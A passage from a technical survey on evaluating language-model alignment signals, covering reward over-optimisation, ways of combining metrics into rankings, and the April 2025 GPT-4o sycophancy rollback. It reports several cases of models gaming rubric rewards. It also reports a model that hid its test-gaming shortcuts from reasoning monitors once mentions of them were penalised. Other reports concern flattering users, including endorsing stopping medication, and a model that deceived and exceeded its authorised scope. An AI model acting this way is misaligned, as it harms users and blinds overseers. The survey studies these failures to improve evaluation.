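Dropping criteria hardly changed the peak held-out scores, but it slowed the decline that followed. With about half the criteria dropped, the largest model still lost 16.4 points on science questions by step 600, compared with 21.5 when none were dropped. Stopping training at the held-out peak would have worked better than dropping criteria and continuing to train.

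The medical gains may just be variation between runs. Nearly every figure in the table comes from one training run, but the researchers trained the 4B medical model twice with 50% dropping. One run averaged 26.2%, as in the table, and the other 23.1%, slightly below the 23.2% of the model trained on every criterion. The 3.1-point difference between the two runs is as large as any medical gain in the table. The 7-point gain on science questions is more convincing, and it was largest on criteria that require analysis, such as comparing findings or stating limitations.

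A refinement drops similarly worded criteria together, because a near-duplicate of a dropped criterion would otherwise keep rewarding the same trick. This raised the later held-out scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain is again on the 4B medical model, but it is measured against the weaker of the two earlier runs, and there is no gain over the stronger one.

Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses did worse than leaving the list unchanged. It averaged 27.0% on medical questions, perhaps because it put the most weight on the criteria that the model was already learning to exploit.

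### Forecasting the human gain before training

A held-out evaluator reveals over-optimisation only once training is under way. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to forecast before any optimisation how much human-rated quality will improve. Their method needs a few hundred items, such as summaries, that each have an automated score and at least two human ratings. They then estimate how the average human rating would change if high-scoring items gradually became more common.

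If K is again the KL divergence, and is small, the gain is approximately

$$\text{gain} \approx A\sqrt{K} + BK, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\,E[JZ], \qquad B = E[JZ^2] - \tfrac{2}{3}\,E[JZ]\,E[Z^3]$$

where J is an item's human rating minus the average rating, and Z is its automated score, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A depends on how closely scores and ratings go together overall. B shows how the gain bends as optimisation concentrates on the highest scores, and the part with Z³ adjusts for lopsided scores. The curve has the same form as the one that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling, with B in place of −β, but here the coefficients come from human ratings that exist before optimisation begins.

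Two scorers that correlate equally with human ratings can therefore produce different gains. In an invented example, human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and two judges' scores correlate with them at 0.5, so A is 0.71 for each judge. If B is 0 for the first judge and −0.5 for the second, the forecast gains at K = 0.1 are 0.22 and 0.17 points. The second judge's gain is smaller because it is less reliable among the responses it scores highest, which are the ones that optimisation selects.

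Choi and colleagues tested the forecasts on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. Most tests used one rater's scores as the signal to optimise and took the target from the other raters, but one test used GPT-4o as the judge. They estimated A and B on 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. Forecasts that used both A and B were more accurate than those that used A alone. More flexible methods, such as isotonic regression, were about as accurate when given the same information.

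The forecasts apply only to very gentle optimisation. The tests stopped at K = 0.1, whereas picking the better of two responses already gives K = 0.19 by the formula for best-of-n sampling. A negative B means the gain is starting to level off, but it doesn't predict when quality will fall. The one test with real training also used a reward model in place of people, and the actual gain was about half the idealised one. The method could help a developer choose between scorers for light filtering, but it could not have predicted the declines on medical and science questions.

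### Benchmark accuracy and results after training

Developers more often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well this accuracy predicts results. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, in areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have seen them.

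Accuracy on the benchmark was a good guide to how well a reward model did in best-of-n sampling. The researchers had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other tests, most of which check answers by fixed rules or against a key. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. The benchmark and best-of-n sampling are similar tasks, since in both a reward model picks from a fixed set of responses that nobody has optimised against it.

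Researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each of 17 reward models, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Before training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse results, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced about equally good models, with averages near the 60.3 that a simpler training method had reached with the same preference data.

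Some reward models with top benchmark scores did much worse than that. This happened when the reward model had been built from a different line of models than the one in training, or had learned from a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe rather than download the model with the highest score. They conclude that high accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

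For each reward model, they reported only the best checkpoint. This is reasonable if developers can identify that checkpoint, but it leaves out what happened later in training. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiment, the models also had similar peaks and differed mainly in how far they fell afterwards. Two reward models with equal results at the best checkpoint may therefore not be equally safe to train against for longer.

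### Keeping an evaluator out of training

A held-out evaluator loses its value if developers use it in training. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the training judge's score for each medical answer with a second judge's, and makes the model learn less from answers on which the two differ suspiciously. Because the second judge influences training, the paper measures the results with a third judge that training never used. The third judge's score rose from 0.271 to 0.317 with the method, and the gap between it and the training judge's score narrowed from 0.294 to 0.232.

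They also prove that no method that looks only at the gap between two scores can detect a trick that raises both by the same amount. This limit applies to held-out judges too, since even models from different developers share many mistakes, as those on Kohli's panel did. Human ratings can fail in the same way if the raters share the tastes that the reward model learned from people, such as a liking for the kind of flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o in 2025.

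Developers can also optimize for a held-out signal unintentionally. If they use a held-out judge to compare 30 checkpoints or ten training recipes and keep the highest-scoring one, they select for that judge's errors, much as best-of-n sampling does. This pressure is far weaker than in training, but the final measurement should still use fresh prompts and preferably human raters.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a clearer case. Developers can read a model's written reasoning to check whether it is taking shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of solving the task. In one small training run, not used for any released model, a penalty on shortcuts also covered this reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts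 became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scorer could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop.

If the number of shortcuts grew in proportion to those features of the solutions, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. A developer who counted only mentions would have recorded a large improvement.

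## Combining the signals into one score or ranking

A developer with several sound signals still has to decide which model to release. If the signals all measure one target quality, the regression described earlier is usually the best way to combine them, because it uses human ratings to set the weight of each automated score. But developers also balance different qualities, such as helpfulness and safety, and no regression can determine how much of one to give up for the other. A combined score then depends on three choices: how to put the measures on a common scale, how much weight to give each one, and whether strength on one can offset weakness on another.

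### A common scale

In this invented example, three models answer the same prompts. People compare each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the human win rate is the share of prompts on which they prefer the model's answer. An LLM judge also scores the answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Reward score | Human win rate | Judge score | Raw average | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
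| A | 4.0 | 0.48 | 7.0 | 3.83 | 0.33 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.56 | 7.4 | 2.99 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.52 | 7.8 | 2.77 | 0.50 |

The raw average puts A first, although both the human raters and the LLM judge rank it last. Reward scores range over 4 points and win rates over 0.08, so moving from the lowest to the highest reward score changes the average fifty times as much as moving from the lowest to the highest win rate. Nobody chose that weighting; it results from the arbitrary units of reward scores. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, warn that differences in scale can let one task dominate a benchmark's average.

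A common remedy is to rescale each measure so that the lowest model gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

B then gets 0.25 for reward, 1 for win rate and 0.5 for the judge's score, and its average of 0.58 puts it first.

That result still depends on which models are in the comparison. Suppose the developer adds model D, with a reward score of −1.0, a win rate of 0.16 and a judge score of 7.6. D is worse than C on every measure, but its low win rate widens the range of win rates from 0.08 to 0.40, which shrinks B's scaled lead over C from 0.5 to 0.1. C now averages 0.70, B 0.63 and A 0.60, so C has overtaken B even though neither model's results have changed.

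Fixed reference points avoid this problem. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* sets random guessing at 0 and a perfect result at 100, so 55% accuracy on a test with four options per question becomes 40. Reward models have no set score for random guessing and no maximum, so an evaluator has to choose the reference points, such as the average scores of two older models on the same prompts.

### How much the weights matter

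Equal weights are as much a choice as any others. In the example with three models, equal weights put B first. If the reward score gets more than half the weight and the other two measures share the rest equally, A comes first. If the judge's score gets more than 43% instead, C comes first. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) defines a benchmark as giving each model a list of scores and letting users request an ordering with their own weights.

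Equal weights also overcount measures that overlap. If the reward model and the judge both respond mainly to polished writing, polish gets about two thirds of the total weight. Adding more measures of the same kind doesn't help. *Position* (2026) likewise argues that adding benchmark tasks doesn't necessarily make a ranking more stable, because the tasks often share design choices and data sources.

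Zhang and Hardt tested how far such choices can move a ranking. They took seven benchmarks that average scores across tasks and simulated replacing some of each task's labels with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on a task without changing their order, so it has the same effect as lowering the task's weight. They then searched for the combination of replacements across tasks that changed the overall ranking most. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, one of the top 100 models moved about 45 places even though no task had more than half its labels replaced, so no weight fell by more than half. This is a worst case, and many of those models probably had similar scores.

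The overall ranking was more sensitive when the order of the models varied more from task to task. The correlation was 0.96 across ten benchmarks, three of which the researchers had built for comparison. Evaluators use several measures because each captures something different, but these differences also make the combined ranking depend on the weights.

### Rankings and irrelevant alternatives

Converting scores to ranks removes differences in scale between the signals. Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024) recommend this in *ONEBench to Test Them All* for combining yes-or-no results, numerical scores and preference votes. They concede that ranks discard the size of the gaps between models, but argue that the order of models carries over to new tests better than their exact scores.

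The simplest way to combine ranks is the Borda count. With three models, a model gets 2 points for ranking first on a measure, 1 for ranking second and 0 for ranking last. Suppose the developer adds D and another weak model, E, which both fall between C and B on the judge's score and come last on the other two measures. The points on each measure then range from 4 down to 0.

| Model | Points among three models (reward + people + judge) | Points among five models |
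|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 |
| B | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 |
| C | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 |

C overtakes B because adding D and E increases C's lead on the judge's score from 1 point to 3, while B still leads by only 1 point on each of the other measures. Yet D and E are worse than C on everything, so they shouldn't affect a developer's choice between B and C. Economists call this principle independence of irrelevant alternatives.

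Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same effect in HELM, a benchmark suite that measures both accuracy and efficiency. HELM ranks models by mean win rate, which always gives the same order as the Borda count. They ranked the 15 most accurate models on a world history test by accuracy, speed and answer length, then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, because Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of 57 subjects.

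A different rule might seem to solve the problem, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that none can do so in general. With at least three models and two measures, no rule that turns every possible set of rankings into one consistent ranking can meet all these conditions:

- If every measure ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- No single measure always decides the result.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the measures order those two models.

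The Borda count fails the last condition. Majority voting between pairs of models meets all three, but doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. In HELM's test of formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only ranks. An average of scores on fixed scales can satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives because it also uses the size of the gaps between scores, but this again raises the question of whether gaps on different measures are comparable.

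Majority voting also works more often than the theorem might suggest. Gordienko and colleagues got the figure of 51 subjects by searching for cycles. Across 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics, majority voting gave a consistent ranking about 94% of the time, or about 81% with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. If the number of measures is odd, majority voting is always consistent when the models can be ordered so that each measure has a single peak. The invented models meet this condition in the order A, B, C, D, E. Reward scores peak at A, win rates at B and judge scores at C, and each measure keeps falling with distance from its peak in either direction. Majority voting therefore ranks B first, C second and A third, with or without D and E.

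If no consistent ranking exists, Gordienko and colleagues look for a model that beats every other. If there is none, they report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning tests, their method produced a full ranking for 40, only a winner for 21 and a shortlist for 18. When majority voting combines alignment signals, a reward model and a judge with shared errors can outvote the human ratings, as described earlier.

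### Bradley–Terry rankings

Public leaderboards usually fit a Bradley–Terry model to votes comparing pairs of language models. This handles missing comparisons well and gives each language model a strength score, not just a rank. But adding other language models can still change which of two ranks higher. If every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry order is the order of total wins, which is also the Borda order. In the invented example, the winner would therefore change from B to C when D and E were added.

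*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists two related faults. A model that wins a majority against every other model may still not rank first, and adding near-copies of a model can change the order of the rest. A developer who enters many versions of one model could therefore affect the ranking of its competitors.

Ghosh and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings. They used Kendall's rank correlation to compare each model's ranking with the ranking by average score. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the correlation was 0.99 for Plackett–Luce and 0.97 for Bradley–Terry. On LMMs-Eval, which tests models that also process images, it was only 0.64 for Plackett–Luce and 0.42 for Bradley–Terry. These correlations measure how closely each method reproduces the ranking by average score, not which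 ranking is right.

### Whether strength may offset weakness

A weighted mean lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another. In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well 13 models used financial data tools, on nine measures that they rescaled and averaged equally. The weakest model, Qwen-3.5-9B, scored only 0.109 for choosing the right tools and got near-minimum grades for its answers. But it made so few tool calls that it got a perfect 1.000 on both efficiency measures, which supplied more than half of its overall score of 0.412.

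The rescaling also raised low scores. The published averages are consistent with dividing each of the six 1-to-5 grades by 5, which makes the lowest grade count as 0.2 instead of 0. A model with perfect efficiency, no correct tool choices and the lowest grade on everything else would therefore have scored 0.36.

A geometric mean multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root, which penalises uneven results. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary mean of 0.70 and a geometric mean of 0.62, while three scores of 0.7 give 0.70 either way. A geometric mean of the nine scores would be 0.32 instead of 0.412 for Qwen-3.5-9B, and 0.77 instead of 0.788 for the top model, Claude Opus 4.6.

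A geometric mean needs a scale with a meaningful zero, because a single zero makes the whole score zero. On the rescaled scores in the first table, B gets 0.5, while A and C get 0 only because rescaling gives the lowest-scoring model 0, however good it is. Raw reward scores can be negative, so they can't be used in a geometric mean.

If a measure has a minimum threshold, high scores on other measures cannot make up for a score below it. Developers often treat safety this way. Suppose a developer instead uses a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on helpfulness and 20% on safety, and a model's share of safe responses falls from 99% to 95%. Unsafe responses are now five times as common, but a one-point rise in helpfulness would keep the combined score the same. Few people would accept that exchange, especially if the harm falls on people who gain nothing from the extra helpfulness.

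Thresholds have costs of their own:

- They ignore differences on either side of the line. With a threshold of 95%, a model at 94.9% fails and one at 95.1% passes, while an improvement from 95.1% to 99% counts for nothing.
- They need many ratings. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of responses are unsafe takes about 300 responses, even if none of them is unsafe.
- Using several thresholds causes more false failures. If an acceptable model has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one.
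- A model can pass a test for harmful answers by refusing nearly everything, so the developer also needs a minimum for helpfulness.

A model can also be scored by its worst result, but this can be very noisy. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports each model's accuracy on its worst category in a test of 253 items. The rarest category had only two items, so accuracy on it could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The standard error was 35 percentage points, more than the 30-point spread between the models.

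Pareto comparison avoids both weights and thresholds. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In the invented example, C dominates D and E, but none of A, B and C dominates another. The method removes clearly worse models but may leave more than one. If 20 models had unrelated rankings on three measures, about seven would remain on average. Pareto comparison can also keep an otherwise poor model that is best on one measure. In the FinTrace test, for example, no model dominates Qwen-3.5-9B, because none matched its step-efficiency score.

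The table compares the methods.

| Method | Needs comparable scales? | Can strength offset weakness? | Can a weak extra model reorder the others? | Result for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | Yes | Yes | Only if the scale depends on the models | B, C, A (equal weights, rescaled) |
| Geometric mean | Yes, with a meaningful zero | Partly | Only if the scale depends on the models | B, then A and C tied |
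| Minimum threshold | No, but needs accurate levels | Not below the threshold | No | A fails if the minimum win rate is 0.50 |
| Borda or Bradley–Terry | No | Yes | Yes | B, C, A, but C, B, A with D and E |
| Pairwise majority | No | Yes | No | B, C, A |
| Pareto comparison | No | No | No | All three remain |

### What one ranking hides when people disagree

All these methods take each measure as given, but a human win rate is already a combination of many people's choices. Khalaf and colleagues study what this hides, using an alternative to rankings called a maximal lottery. For models i and j, let the margin be

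$$M_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij} - w_{ji}}{n_{ij}}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of votes for i over j, and $n_{ij}$ is the total number of votes between them. A lottery p gives each model a probability, such as its share of users' requests. A maximal lottery is the p that maximises

$$\min_q \; p^\top M q$$

where q is any rival lottery. On average, no model or mixture of models beats it. If one model beats all the others, it gets the whole probability. If the votes form a cycle, several models share it. Near-copies of a model only divide that model's share.

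However, a maximal lottery can change abruptly when the mix of users changes. In an example from the paper, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1, by the same margin. If 51% of users are English speakers, model 1 beats model 2 easily and model 3 narrowly, so the lottery always picks model 1. At 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the lottery picks each of them about half the time.

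Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which maximise the worst result across a range of possible user mixes. In the example, if any mix is possible, the lottery picks model 1 with probability two thirds and model 2 with probability one third. This lottery wins at least 40% of votes in either group against any model, whereas model 1 alone wins only 20% against model 3 among Spanish speakers.

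They applied both methods to votes from LMArena, the public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, and grouped the votes by the language of the prompt. The ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. For the five pairs of models on which language groups disagreed most, two randomly chosen groups preferred different models 42% to 47% of the time. These are the most extreme pairs, so they don't show how common such reversals are. But on votes kept out of the calculation, robust lotteries raised the win rate in the worst-served group and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones, so the differences between groups weren't just noise.

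Splitting votes by group works only if the evaluator knows which groups matter. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that pairwise vote totals may not reveal those groups. In one example population, 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In a second, users have ten different rankings, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Both populations produce the same vote shares for every pair of models, so Bradley–Terry ranks the models from a to f in both. The top three include every user's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three models that 40% of users like least.

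To prevent this, Haghtalab and colleagues use a condition called local stability. A list of the top k models fails the condition if more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. In the divided population, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c, which is more than one third, so the list fails. Replacing c with f fixes it. An evaluator needs several votes from the same person to detect the problem, because single votes from different people can't show that the people who prefer f to a also prefer it to b and c.

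In a simulation based on LMArena data, the Bradley–Terry ranking of 20 models broke this condition for the top four and top five when users' tastes clustered tightly around types of prompt. It did so less often, or not at all, when tastes were more scattered. The researchers' own rankings were stable throughout. However, the users were artificial, and the new methods have to choose which models each person compares, so developers can't apply them to votes they have already collected. The mathematical guarantee for a single list is also about 16 times looser than the condition, so it excludes nothing for lists of 16 models or fewer. The example is more convincing than the remedy because it proves that a leaderboard could fail a large minority even with unlimited votes.

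### Leaving out one measure at a time

Before relying on a combined ranking, evaluators can recalculate it without each measure in turn. For the first three invented models, with equal weights and scores rescaled to 0–1, this gives:

| Measures used | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.50 | B |
| Without reward scores | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | B and C |
| Without human win rates | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | A and C |
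| Without judge scores | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.25 | B |

B falls from first to last without the human win rates. People's choices may be the best evidence available, so this doesn't necessarily count against B, but the developer should check those choices before releasing it, for example by collecting more of them. B's lead would be less trustworthy if it depended on the reward score instead.

Chang and colleagues ran this test on four models that classified how firmly Japanese companies had committed themselves in answers to investors. They used five accuracy measures and three ranking rules: Bradley–Terry, Borda and Ranked Pairs, which accepts the clearest pairwise wins first and skips any that would create a cycle. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first and GPT-5.4 second every time. Third place varied:

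| Measures used | Bradley–Terry | Borda | Ranked Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Qwen | Gemini | Gemini |
| Without exact accuracy | Qwen | Qwen | Qwen |
| Without macro-F1 (category average) | Qwen | Qwen | Qwen |
| Without accuracy within one step | Gemini | Gemini | Gemini |
| Without weighted kappa | Qwen | Gemini | Gemini |
| Without worst-category accuracy | Qwen | Qwen | Qwen |

The researchers trace the disagreement between ranking rules to two uninformative measures, worst-category accuracy and accuracy within one step of the right label. Always guessing the most common label scores 91% on the second measure. Without these two measures, all three rules rank Gemini third. But a near-tie between Gemini and Qwen explains most of the pattern. Gemini's accuracy was only 1.2 percentage points higher than Qwen's, with a 95% interval from 5.1 points lower to 7.5 points higher. Agreement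 among the rules doesn't remove that uncertainty, so a tie for third place would be fairer.

The test also can't detect a fault that all the signals share. If every signal favours long answers, leaving out any one of them will give much the same ranking.

### The case for and against a single score

The main argument for a single score is that a developer has to choose one checkpoint from a training run and usually one default model for users, which requires ranking the candidates. Without a formula, the people making the decision still weigh the measures against one another, but nobody else can see how. Others can challenge written weights, and fixing them before the results arrive stops a developer from emphasising whichever measure ranks its preferred model first.

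However, a single score doesn't show why a model scored as it did. An overall score of 0.412 doesn't reveal that Qwen-3.5-9B was efficient mainly because it did so little. A single score is also easier to optimize for. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warns that heavy reliance on one leaderboard may lead developers to fit their models to it without making real progress. When groups of users want different things, the model that is best on average may suit some groups badly.

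These objections apply mostly to a score that replaces the separate measures rather than accompanying them. A reasonable procedure is to apply safety thresholds first, remove any dominated models, and order the rest by a weighted mean on fixed scales, with weights chosen in advance. If leaving out one measure or slightly changing the weights produces a different winner, the evidence supports only a shortlist, and the developer must choose from it on other grounds, such as cost or the needs of particular users.

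## What to do when the signals conflict

A weighted average turns a conflict between signals into a middling score, and a majority vote discards the minority result. Either can hide a fault that only one signal can detect. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had done well on the company's measurements but had worried some of its expert testers, and withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

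The update changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

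Before the launch, OpenAI checked the model in four ways. Offline evaluations covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions by thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company calls a "vibe check".

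The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. No pre-launch evaluation tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone, and it launched the update because users had liked the model.

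OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports, including one that ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

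Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. Whether the warning named sycophancy matters because a developer can test for a named fault straight away, but has to investigate a vague unease first.

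### The argument for releasing

The argument for launching the update was roughly this:

1. The offline tests and the user trial both gave good results.
2. Good results are evidence that a model has no serious fault.
3. Two good results outweigh one doubt.
4. Measurements deserve more weight than impressions.
5. OpenAI should therefore release the model.

The good results on the offline tests were almost no evidence about whether the model flattered its users. A good result is evidence against a fault only if a faulty model would have been less likely to get it. None of these tests measured sycophancy, so a sycophantic model would have passed them almost as often as a sound one.

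The user trial was even less reassuring. People tend to like flattery, so their approval was, if anything, weak evidence that the model was flattering them. The trial was also only partly independent of training, because OpenAI judged the model by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks it had used to train it.

Counting the results for and against a model treats them all as equally informative. Ten passes on tests that can't detect sycophancy don't outweigh one person noticing it. Measurements usually deserve more weight than impressions, but only for the qualities they measure. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that a developer checks hundreds of signals before a release, and warns that having so many makes it easy to assume they cover everything.

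### Weighing each result by what it could detect

A likelihood ratio expresses how informative a result is. It is the chance of getting the result if the fault is present, divided by the chance if it is absent. A ratio of 1 means the result is uninformative. Bayes' rule combines the ratios with the odds of a fault before any testing:

$$\text{odds of a fault after testing} = \text{odds before} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times LR_3$$

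In this invented example, one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, so the initial odds are 1 to 9.

| Result | Chance if faulty | Chance if sound | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a fault so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 10% |
| Offline tests passed | 93.1% | 95% | 0.98 | 9.8% |
| Users like the update | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Expert testers raise a doubt | 50% | 10% | 5 | 45% |

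Two of the three results look favourable, but the probability of a fault has risen from 10% to about 45%. At that level, it is better to hold the update back if releasing a faulty update does more than 1.2 times as much harm as delaying a sound one. Without the testers' doubt, the harm would have to be about six times as high.

A targeted test would have been more useful than arguing about the existing evidence. Suppose a sycophancy test catches 80% of faulty updates and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones. A pass would lower the probability of a fault from 45% to 15%, and a fail would raise it to 93%. Such tests existed at the time; Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

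Multiplying the ratios assumes that the results are independent of one another among faulty updates and among sound ones. That may not hold here, because a warmer tone could both please users and worry testers even if it is harmless. If testers raise doubts about one in six of the sound updates that users like, instead of one in ten, the ratio for their doubt falls from 5 to 3 and the final probability of a fault falls to 33%. With the original ratio of 5, three independent doubts would raise the probability to 95%, but three testers who have talked to one another may be repeating a single impression.

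### The case against relying on testers

The ratio of 5 is a guess, and the true figure could be much lower. Lambert points out that models often seem odd before release and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them. If testers have doubts about 60% of faulty updates and 40% of sound ones, the ratio is only 1.5 and the final probability is 20%.

A rule that any doubt blocks a release would also block many sound updates. If ten testers each independently had doubts about 10% of sound updates, 65% of sound updates would draw at least one objection. Blocking an update also delays its improvements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the version the company restored in April was itself too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The example also illustrates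 a limit of A/B tests, which can't reveal a fault that the new and current versions share.

The episode is well known partly because the testers were right. No published record shows how often OpenAI's testers had doubts about updates that turned out well. The company had also made only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, too few to estimate how often testers' doubts are right. Developers could start such a record by having testers write down their doubts, and how confident they are, before each launch.

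The objections are reasons not to let every doubt stop a release, but a doubt can still justify a short investigation. In this case, a day or two spent on conversations in which users made false claims or described harmful plans would probably have been enough to find the fault, since it was obvious to the public within a weekend.

OpenAI had mostly used its evaluations of hallucination and deception to track progress, not to block launches directly. After the rollback, it said it would treat such behaviour, along with problems with reliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It also committed to acting on proxy measurements or qualitative evidence even when A/B test results look good. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that outsiders could not verify the changes.

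Later events support part of the promise. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked. OpenAI had also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before OpenAI's own staff use it. But according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting its actions. Because measurements supported the cancellation, it doesn't show what the company would do if testers' impressions were again the only evidence against a model with good results.

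### Patterns of conflict

Signals also conflict during routine evaluation, long before a launch. The pattern of disagreement narrows down the cause, and a small follow-up test can often distinguish between the remaining explanations.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| One signal is higher by a constant amount | Leniency, or a different reading of the criteria | Spell out the standard and score the same responses again |
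| Two signals agree overall but reverse on one type of prompt | A blind spot in one of them, or chance | Collect new ratings for that type, then alter one feature of the responses at a time |
| Users like responses that experts reject | Flattery, expectations or different priorities | Have other people rate the responses blind, and follow up with the users later |
| People are split among themselves | Noise, unclear guidelines or different values | Ask the same people again and compare groups |

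### A constant offset

*PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how models can use psychology to refuse requests well, compared an LLM judge with two human annotators on 50 responses. The judge rated how well the refusals drew on psychology an average of 0.56 points higher than the first annotator did and 0.94 points higher than the second. *PsychoSafe* suggests that the annotators judged the responses against psychological theory in general, while the LLM assessed only whether they were reasonable given the little the user had written. It leaves open which standard is better, since psychologists usually know more about a client than one message reveals.

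Going by the figures, the two annotators also differed by 0.38 points, so the offset depends partly on which one the judge is compared with. An evaluator could test the paper's explanation by adding the intended standard to the criteria and running the judge again. If the offset disappears, the judge had been applying a different standard, and if it stays the same, the judge is probably just lenient.

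If two signals differ by the same amount for every model, the difference matters only when a model has to reach a pass mark. In that case, the human ratings deserve more trust, provided the raters are the people whose acceptance defines the target quality.

### A reversal on one type of prompt

High overall agreement can hide poor agreement on a small group of prompts. If a judge agrees with people 90% of the time on most prompts but only 40% of the time on a type that makes up 5% of the test, its overall agreement is still 87.5%.

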